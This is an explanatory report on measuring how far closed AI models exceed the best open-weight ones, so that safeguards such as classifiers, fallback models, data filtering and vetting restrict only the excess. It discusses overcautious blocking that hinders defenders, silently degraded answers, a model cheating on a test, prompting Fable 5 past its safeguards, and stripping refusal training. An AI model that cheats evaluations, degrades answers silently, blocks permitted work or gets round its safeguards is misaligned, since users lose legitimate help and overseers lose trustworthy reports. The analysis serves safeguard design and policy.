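# Measuring how far an AI model exceeds the best open models, for safeguards that restrict only the excess

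## What it means to restrict only what open models cannot do

An excess-only safeguard restricts only what an AI model can do beyond the best models anyone can already obtain, and leaves its other abilities available. This matters mainly in computer intrusion and biology, where defenders and vaccine researchers need the same skills as attackers, so blocking the whole field would also harm legitimate work. The approach requires measuring how much more the model can do than freely available ones, and judging how far to trust the result.

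### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, counts a model as open-weight if its weights are published. The developer may keep the training data and code private, so the popular name "open source" usually does not fit.

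People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either in a chat application or through an interface that takes requests from their software. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, while Z.AI's GLM-5.2 is open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with all their data and code. The distinction that matters here is whether people can download the weights.

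Open weights matter because most safeguards are part of the service a developer runs, not part of the weights. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or answers and stop the exchange, and it monitors use for signs of malice and closes the accounts of people who abuse the service. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own machines gets only the refusal training. No classifier checks their requests, and the developer can't monitor their use or cut off their access.

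The refusal training is also easy to undo. Tse and colleagues report that further training on a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. One competent team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for attackers who lack the skill, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

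Not everyone who can download an open-weight model can use it. The largest ones need substantial computing power to run and more to modify, and Tse and colleagues conclude that misuse of the most capable open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

### What misuse evaluations are for

A cyber misuse evaluation gives a model the tasks an attacker would have to complete, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), guidance from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, recommends starting from a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attack requires. Evaluators can then relate a test result to harm by looking at which step it affects. A model that removes the hardest step may change a great deal, but speeding up a step attackers already find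 easy changes little.

Biology evaluations serve the same purpose for the steps towards a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because biology testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

Testers usually remove a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. OpenAI, for example, estimates its models' maximum cyber capability by running an evaluation without the classifiers that protect its public service. The result is an absolute score for what the model could do for an attacker. Testers would also have to test other systems to find out whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

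### The argument for restricting only the excess

If anyone can download a model with a given ability, blocking that ability on a closed service burdens legitimate users and stops few attackers, who can switch to the open model. Restrictions should therefore cover only what the closed model can do that open models cannot.

Anthropic gives the clearest statement of this approach by a developer, in its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The company aims to block what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of software flaws that "other widely available models cannot" identify. Where many models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers do when flaws are found. It applies this reasoning to only part of cybersecurity. It blocks ransomware,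 malware development and sabotage of physical equipment whatever other models can do, because it considers them much more useful to attackers than to defenders. At launch, it also blocked almost all biology queries, since sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. The researchers had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes model weights. Every model that Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration.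 Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, because its product was off the market. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that this caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. If the comparison was right, users got very little protection in exchange for those false alarms.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, argues in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that the restrictions do nothing to slow attackers who have open-weight and foreign models.

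In a second case, in July, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main public host of open-weight models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This meant submitting real attack commands in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The episode is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but it does little to show that attackers escape safeguards by turning to open weights, because OpenAI later said the incident happened during one of its own internal evaluations, run with the classifiers off. Hugging Face also said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

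The claim that blocking stops few attackers is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Switching to an open-weight model is harder for some attackers than for others. A state agency can run any open model. A novice may lack the hardware, or may never learn which modified model to look for, and Bengio and colleagues accept that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But hosting companies run open models for paying customers, so a novice does not necessarily need hardware. The argument therefore looks stronger for skilled, well-funded attackers than for novices, who are often the main concern in biology.

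### Baseline, excess and ceiling in an invented example

Suppose a laboratory plants 100 flaws in some software and counts how many each model finds. Two open-weight models, A and B, find 40 and 35 flaws, and together they find 48 different ones. A new closed model finds 45 of those 48 and another 25 that neither open model found, for a total of 70.

- The **comparison baseline** is the exact set of systems, settings and date against which the laboratory compares the new model. Here it consists of A and B, with the tools and computing budget they had, on the day of the test.
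- **Excess capability** is what a model can do in a domain that the comparison baseline cannot. Here it is the 25 flaws.
- The **capability ceiling** is the level of performance that an excess-only safeguard lets through. A perfect safeguard would let the closed model report the 45 flaws and withhold the 25.

The measured excess depends on how the comparison is set up. A laboratory that compares only total scores, and only with the better open model, gets an excess of 30 instead of 25. If model A would have found ten of the 25 flaws with a larger computing budget, the true excess was 15, and the safeguard withholds ten flaws that an attacker could find anyway. If the baseline also includes a rival closed model that finds 20 of the 25, the excess drops to five.

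That last change restricts the baseline to the open frontier, meaning the best performance that publicly downloadable models reach in a given domain on a given date. It is a policy choice as much as a methodological one. Anthropic's phrase "widely available models" includes closed competitors, and most of the models in its June comparison were closed. A closed competitor has its own safeguards, and its developer can tighten them or withdraw the model, but nobody can do either once a model's weights are in circulation. The open frontier is therefore a stricter and better justified standard.

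How serious a breach is also depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a critical software flaw from December 2021. Tricking a model into finding the flaw that month would have been a serious breach, assuming no other tool could find it. Doing so today would add nothing, because every scanner detects it.

### Marginal risk, turned round

Restricting only the excess is based on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The idea entered the AI debate as a way to judge whether developers should publish weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave it its standard form in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, following an earlier policy brief that *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. They were responding to a habit of counting anything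 harmful an open model could produce as a risk of openness. For example, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the public internet already did too.

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security and set out six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models.
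3. Establish the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily new defences could meet the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also assessed two cases themselves. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same ones. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they judged it considerable, because people could adapt open image models to depict a specific person and amateurs could then use them. The method has held up better than the judgement about software flaws, which dates from the period of Llama 2 and is no guide to current models.

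An excess-only safeguard depends on what a closed model adds to the capabilities of existing open models, so the open models are the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues instead asked what an open release adds when closed models and search engines are already available. Their framework allows for this baseline because it leaves room for other reference points. Publishing weights is irrevocable, so their comparison informs a single decision, whereas a developer that runs a closed service can adjust its safeguards at any time and has to keep measuring to know when it should.

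Excess capability is also narrower than marginal risk, because it leaves out the defences in the third and fifth steps and doesn't account for who wants to do harm. A model could far exceed the open frontier at something defenders handle easily, or slightly exceed it at the one task whose difficulty has prevented a catastrophe. A measured excess is therefore evidence about marginal risk, but estimating that risk also requires a threat model.

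*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Under its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft weighs the uplift a model provides over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models". Companies use different baselines, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised the question of whether a company may include its own earlier systems in the baseline. A baseline that includes the most dangerous models available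 can make each new model look safe while, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns, the total risk keeps growing.

An excess-only safeguard works only if it meets three requirements. The developer must specify the baseline's models, tools, budget and date precisely enough that someone else could rebuild it. The measured difference must be reliable, because overestimating the open models gives attackers abilities that those models lack, and underestimating them takes useful abilities away from everyone else. The ceiling must also rise as open models improve. Suppose, in the invented example, that an open model released three months later finds 12 of the 25 withheld flaws. The true excess is then 13, and a safeguard that still withholds all 25 is again restricting what anyone can get from a downloaded model.

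## Safeguards that can hold a model to a ceiling

The perfect safeguard in the invented example lets the model report 45 flaws and withholds 25. No mechanism in use sorts a model's answers that finely. Developers can instead hand a risky request to a weaker model, weaken the model in training, keep a subject out of its training text, or give the full model only to people they have checked. Both the measurement a developer needs and the resulting ceiling depend on the method.

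### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answered flagged requests in place of Fable 5. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and its early data showed that more than 95% of sessions had none.

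The cyber check has two stages, according to SC Media, which drew on the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). First, a probe screens the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for signs of misuse. A classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a block even when the user's message is harmless. A block can also come partway through an answer.

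In the chat applications, the system then re-runs the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a block then pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the model through its API get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their program receives a reason for the stop but no answer.

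On a flagged request, the user gets at most what Opus 4.8 can do, so Opus 4.8 is the ceiling. That ceiling is above zero, since Opus 4.8 was among the models that matched Fable 5 when Anthropic checked the Amazon report, but testing is needed to determine how far above. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong as a general statement.

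Two details complicate that test. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request, so for plainly harmful requests the effective ceiling is lower than the model's raw ability. Opus also takes over a conversation that Fable 5 has already worked on, so it may get further than it would from a blank start if Fable 5 did the hard part before the classifier fired. To find the ceiling, a laboratory should test the two models together as users encounter them, test Opus 4.8 alone, and run the best open-weight models on the same tasks. If the open models do better, the fallback is withholding help that anyone could get from a downloaded model, and if they do worse, it is letting some excess capability through.

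In Anthropic's launch results, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyber tasks. Anthropic ran those tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests with no fallback, so they evaluated the classifiers and did not measure the level of the ceiling.

Fallback also makes ordinary benchmark scores harder to interpret. In the tests published with the next version, Fable 5.1, Opus models completed most of the tasks on which safeguards intervened, and on a few benchmarks such tasks scored zero. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that this probably lowered the scores. Subtracting an open model's score from a published Fable score may therefore understate the closed model's excess.

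### Which model is the ceiling now

The fallback model now depends on the kind of request. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology. The table compares the launch arrangement with the latest one Anthropic has described for each kind of request.

| Request | At launch, June 2026 | Latest description |
|---|---|---|
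| Writing exploits, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Finding flaws in source code | Opus 4.8 if flagged | Fable itself, since version 5.1 |
| Biology research and drug development | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Everyday medical and school biology questions | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Mostly Fable itself, since August |
| Building frontier language models | Fable, with hidden limits | An Opus model, with a notice |

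The ceiling in biology rose when Opus 5 took over. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 answers biology and chemistry questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5 in those fields. For cyber requests, Opus 5 has its own fallback, which is again Opus 4.8.

The cyber ceiling has therefore stayed where it was in June, although Anthropic has released stronger Opus models since. One possible reason is that moving the cyber fallback up to an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would give the public more cyber ability than Anthropic was reserving for vetted users a version earlier. Anthropic's own scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 (the version of Fable 5.1 that only vetted users could get), and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. A developer that sets its ceiling by choosing among its own models has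 only a few options, and the gaps between them can be large.

The other source of imprecision is the classifier, which decides what to block by the kind of request. Anthropic has it block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones, and made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A classifier for an excess-only safeguard would have to determine whether another model could have done the same task, which is harder. For software flaws, nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until somebody has found it.

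Better classifiers can still narrow the margin. In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on rewritten rules that describe harmless uses in detail. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, which gave ordinary users back much of the access they had lost. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the ceiling for researchers did not change.

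### The dispute over hidden limits

Fable 5 launched with a fourth safeguard, which limited its help with work towards building frontier language models and was at first invisible to users. According to the system card, quoted at length in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 would keep answering but less effectively, without notifying users or switching them to another model. The methods included altering the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations as it runs) and small amounts of extra training. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it was worried that the model would speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

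Researchers objected at once, partly to the restriction itself and partly to users not being told about it. The essay argues that a silent limit is probably harder to get round, because a visible block shows an attacker which attempts failed, and automated attacks on classifiers use that signal. But it also points out that users cannot report a false alarm they never see, and that safety researchers whose work resembles frontier development could not tell whether they were getting the model's full capability. The essay also asks why, if silent limits are so much more robust, Anthropic did not use them for cyber requests, where the stakes seem higher.

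On 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (post reproduced in WinBuzzer, 2026). It then revised the system card to match.

Keeping limits secret would be a particular problem for an excess-only safeguard. An outside laboratory that tests a model under hidden limits can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the limit, so it can't check the excess or the ceiling. One advantage of steering is that a developer can in principle vary its strength, and so choose a capability level more finely than by switching models. The developer could disclose the steering without losing this advantage.

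### Weakening the model in training

A developer can also try to make the model itself worse at the dangerous task. Anthropic described the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.7 as "differentially reduced", meaning that it tried in training to lower them relative to the model's other abilities. To judge how well this worked, one would need scores for the same model trained without the reduction, both in cyber and in neighbouring skills such as ordinary programming. A low cyber score alone does not show that the training reduced the model's ability, and a refusal does not measure ability.

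The exploit demonstration from the Amazon report would not reveal a reduction at the top of the capability range, because even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could do the task.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

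That is a real reduction, but it comes nowhere near holding the model to the previous model's level. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill in programming and in working through long tasks, which the developer wants to keep. There is also no sign that Moonshot aimed for 81%, since it removed a category of text and then measured the result.

If a developer intends to publish a model's weights, as Moonshot did in November, training is nearly the only place to put a lasting limit, because fallback works only on a service. Once people can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, its capabilities are part of the open frontier, and closed developers that use an excess-only safeguard have to count its 81% in their baseline.

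### Keeping a subject out of pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A model that never reads about a subject during pretraining should know less about it, and an attacker should need more effort to teach it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to judge the flagged ones.

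The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. How much a filtered model can help an attacker therefore depends on what the attacker can look up, and testing the model without tools will underestimate its ceiling.

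In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could train a model against text on a dangerous subject, going beyond leaving that text out. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

A classifier ranked the documents in a collection of educational web pages by medical content. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of the collection's tokens, and trained on the rest. They kept the top 5% aside for a second purpose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step on those medical documents in the reverse direction. With θ for the model's parameters, η for the size of a step and L for the error in predicting the next token, the two kinds of step are, in simplified form:

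- Ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(retained text)
- Suppression step: θ ← θ + cη ∇L(medical text)

The symbol ∇L stands for the direction in which the error grows fastest. Ordinary training improves predictions by moving against this direction. The suppression step does the reverse, which makes predictions of medical text worse. The multiplier c sets the strength of the suppression step, and was 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest.

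To simulate an attacker, Glarou and Jaggi then trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered collection. They compared suppression with document filtering, removal of single medical tokens, and RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject.

| Method | Tokens to recover, 113M-parameter model | Tokens to recover, 1.03B-parameter model |
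|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, the attack took about 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size. Suppression made general prediction only slightly worse, but it had a larger effect on biology. With suppression, the largest model's error on biology questions was 0.59 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 higher with filtering alone.

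The 2.09 million tokens used in the attack are still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the largest model. Anyone able to run the model could afford that much training. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed models had lost their advantage over token filtering on medical questions. The models are also tiny by 2026 standards, and the trend with size may not continue to frontier models.

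Filtering withstood 300 million tokens in one study and failed after 0.1 million in the other, but the figures shouldn't be compared directly because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of biological threats, a narrow subject. Glarou and Jaggi measured only when the filtered model could predict medical prose as well as the unfiltered model did, and medicine is a broad subject that overlaps with much of the text they kept.

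Filtering is an imprecise way to set a ceiling because it selects documents by subject. To restrict only the excess, a developer would have to know which documents teach a model the things that open models cannot yet do, and nobody has a method for identifying them. Suppression has an adjustable strength, c. Glarou and Jaggi varied c and measured how much each increase raised the model's resistance to relearning the subject and how it affected general ability. But no experiment has linked a value of c to a chosen score on a dangerous task.

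### Lifting the ceiling for people the developer has checked

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission, and their requests look like an attacker's. The requests differ in who is making them and under what authority. Anthropic says the same of the tasks it classes as high-risk but dual-use, and it blocks them on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

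Anthropic offers those people Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser safeguards. In June, it gave Mythos 5 to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards still on, so that it could lift the ceiling in one domain at a time. By November, it was taking applications through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, both of which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.

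Vetting controls who can use a model's abilities but doesn't limit the abilities themselves. Its main measurement problem is establishing who users are and what they intend to do, which benchmarks can't help with. Capability comparisons still matter for deciding which tasks should require vetting.

Vetting also reduces the harm when errors elsewhere set a ceiling too low, because the people hurt most can apply to have it lifted. How much it helps depends on who is accepted. At the launch of Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could get access, so a small security team abroad did not benefit. Anthropic's Claude Security is a partial remedy. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review, but the customer can't ask the model for anything else.

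Fable and Mythos give a developer a few settings per domain, while research on least-privilege language models aims for a continuous setting. The name comes from a rule in computer security that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to the inside of a model in *No More, No Less*. One component reads the request, another decides how much of the model's internal computation the request may use, and a third enforces the limit, which the operator can reverse. They report suppressing chosen abilities with limited damage to others. Of these designs, theirs comes closest to a ceiling that a developer could set at any level. But it limits computation rather than ability directly, so a developer would have to test which setting brings a model down to the level of the best open ones.

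### Where the levels come from

No documentation shows that any of these ceilings was based on the capabilities of the best open models. The fallback ceilings are whatever Anthropic's weaker models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro's level is the capability that remained after Moonshot removed the data. The pretraining studies did not target a particular level, and the vetting schemes depend on who the user is.

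Anthropic's rule against high-uplift vulnerability finding on Fable 5 comes closest to being an exception, because it refers to other developers' models, including closed ones. But the published rule doesn't specify which models to compare against, what test to use, or how reliably another model must find a flaw before Fable 5 may report it. Anthropic was also stricter in practice than the rule. It classed vulnerability finding "that other models or tools can already do" as low-risk, but said it still blocked a large fraction of such low-risk requests as part of its safety margin.

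Anthropic then changed the rules with Fable 5.1, letting the model look for software flaws but redirecting exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs to Opus. In the announcement, the permission does not depend on what other models can find. Anthropic's stated reasons are fewer false alarms and the value of the work to defenders, and it does not mention progress in open models. For source code, Anthropic seems to have replaced the relative standard with a simpler division by task.

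Anthropic compares its models with others when it defends its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from 12 June, it argued that the safeguards make the model's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, for comparison. In August, it justified its biology restrictions by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities available nowhere else. Anthropic has used these claims about excess capability to explain why a safeguard should exist, but not to set the point at which it stops applying.

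A developer has sensible reasons to answer flagged requests with its own older model. It can test that model without restrictions, and it has a record of how people have misused it. The model is also already on sale, so using it adds little to what the same customer could get anyway. But this compares the answer with the company's own products, and the older model can end up ahead of or behind the best open models as new ones appear.

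A developer that wanted the open frontier as its ceiling could get close to it by sending flagged requests to the best open-weight model, which it is usually allowed to run on its own machines. The customer would then get roughly what a download provides. However, a hosted model also serves novices who could not have run the download themselves, so the developer would have to keep its own safeguards around it. It would also have to decide which open model is best in the relevant domain, and what tools and computing budget to give it.

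## Choosing the systems to compare with, and testing them at full strength

Before an evaluator can say which open model is best in a domain, they have to decide what kind of access counts, from what date, and at what cost to the user, and whether one model or several should represent open models. These decisions can change the measured excess as much as a new model does. The evaluator then has to test each model thoroughly enough that its score reflects what it can do.

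### What counts as publicly available

The main reason to limit the baseline to open-weight models is that a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. There is still a case for counting closed services that anyone can sign up for, because refusing to find a flaw achieves little while a rival's chatbot will find it. But the rival can later withdraw its model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Counting closed models also risks circularity, since two closed developers could each cite the other when loosening a safeguard, even if no open model were nearly as capable.

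Only models with downloadable weights should count when setting a capability ceiling. An evaluator who also wants to know what closed services offer should report that separately and test those services with their safeguards on, as the public gets them. Many published scores were not produced that way. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warns that the results do not reflect public deployment.

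Some cases near the boundary need a rule too:

- **Restrictive licences.** GLM-5.3 does not carry the permissive MIT licence that GLM-5.2 had. This may matter to a company's lawyers, but a criminal will ignore it, so the model counts.
- **Downloads that require approval.** If the developer really screens applicants, the model is closer to a closed one until copies circulate. If approval is automatic, it counts.
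- **Modified copies.** Hugging Face lists 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and three versions with further training. Anyone can download those as well, so a modified copy that beats the original belongs in the baseline.

### When a model joins the baseline

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish its weights that day. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would first spend two weeks testing and strengthening its controls, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

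The hosted version of GLM-5.3 launched in stages. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use it on the day of the announcement, and API access was to follow (杨, *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, 2026). Axios also described a tiered programme for selected security partners. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (KIberblick, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

For an excess-only safeguard, GLM-5.3 joined the baseline on 28 August, when Z.ai released its weights. Until then, Z.ai could screen risky requests and monitor the model's activity, and could still have decided to withhold the weights. The delay was also meant for hardening the model, which 杨 reported would limit its potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. The model people used in mid-August was therefore not necessarily the one they could download two weeks later. The model card released with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives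 the same scores on two main cyber benchmarks that Z.ai had announced on 14 August, so those scores can't show whether the hardening reduced any of the model's capabilities.

The security company Irregular avoided this problem by testing the officially released checkpoint, the saved set of weights that people download (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

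Testing a model before its weights are released is still useful, but the results can be less certain. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. A week after launch, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave defenders an early warning, but the institutes could run only some of their tests on the hosted model. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. An early result like this is good enough to start preparing a change to the ceiling, but the change itself should wait for a test of the downloaded weights.

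Announcements are also a poor guide to dates because people may already be using a model under another name. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were already using a model called Ox Alpha when Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. The date a model's weights were released is easier to check.

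Counting an open model only from the release of its weights means the safeguard keeps blocking some things the hosted model could already do. For GLM-5.3, that would have lasted 14 days. This delay seems acceptable, because once the weights are out, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Whether an attacker can afford to run it

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. In its original form, each parameter takes up 16 bits and the whole model about 1,500 gigabytes. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running it, which leaves little more than two bits per parameter. Compression that heavy usually reduces a model's ability somewhat. Somebody with one expensive workstation may therefore be able to run GLM-5.3 without getting the performance that evaluators measured.

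The hardware needed to run a large model is a weak reason for leaving it out of the baseline, because an attacker can rent the machines. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Professional criminals and many amateurs can afford that. The useful figure is the cost of an attempt, whether the attacker owns or rents the hardware.

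Evaluators often assume how much an attacker can spend without stating it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the test begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. An evaluator could apply this by keeping every open-weight model in the main baseline and publishing the cost of each attempt. If a safeguard is meant mainly for novices, a second baseline could include only the systems that a person with little money and no help could get running. The model's excess over this second baseline would be larger and would justify a stricter safeguard, but only against novices.

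### One model, or the best result on each task

In the invented example of 100 planted flaws, a comparison with open model A alone leaves out the eight flaws that only model B found. An attacker who can download one model can download both, so the fairer baseline for a safeguard is everything at least one open model can do.

A large pool of models is more likely than a single model to solve a task by luck. Suppose ten open models each solve a hard task on one attempt in ten. The chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a closed model with the same ability gets a single attempt, the open models will look much stronger, although none of them is better. Giving both sides the same total number of attempts removes this advantage, as does counting a task as solved only if some model solves it repeatedly.

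*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, notes a related bias in the other direction. The first model to reach a given score tends to be one that scored unusually high by chance. This favours the side with more models in the test, which on most benchmarks is the closed side.

Pooling also assumes that the attacker can tell which of several answers is right. With software this is often easy, because an exploit either works or fails. In biology, a novice has no quick way to choose between two plausible protocols, and a wrong one may waste weeks of laboratory work before anyone notices. The best single model is therefore probably the more realistic baseline for biology. If evaluators publish which tasks each model solved, identified by number if the content is sensitive, others can calculate the excess over both the pool and the best single model.

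### A separate baseline for each domain

The strongest open model overall may not be the strongest at the dangerous task. At launch, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The table shows that result alongside scores from Z.ai's own tests.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (general ability) | 60 | 60 |
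| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (exploits, out of 869 tasks) | 105 | 36 |

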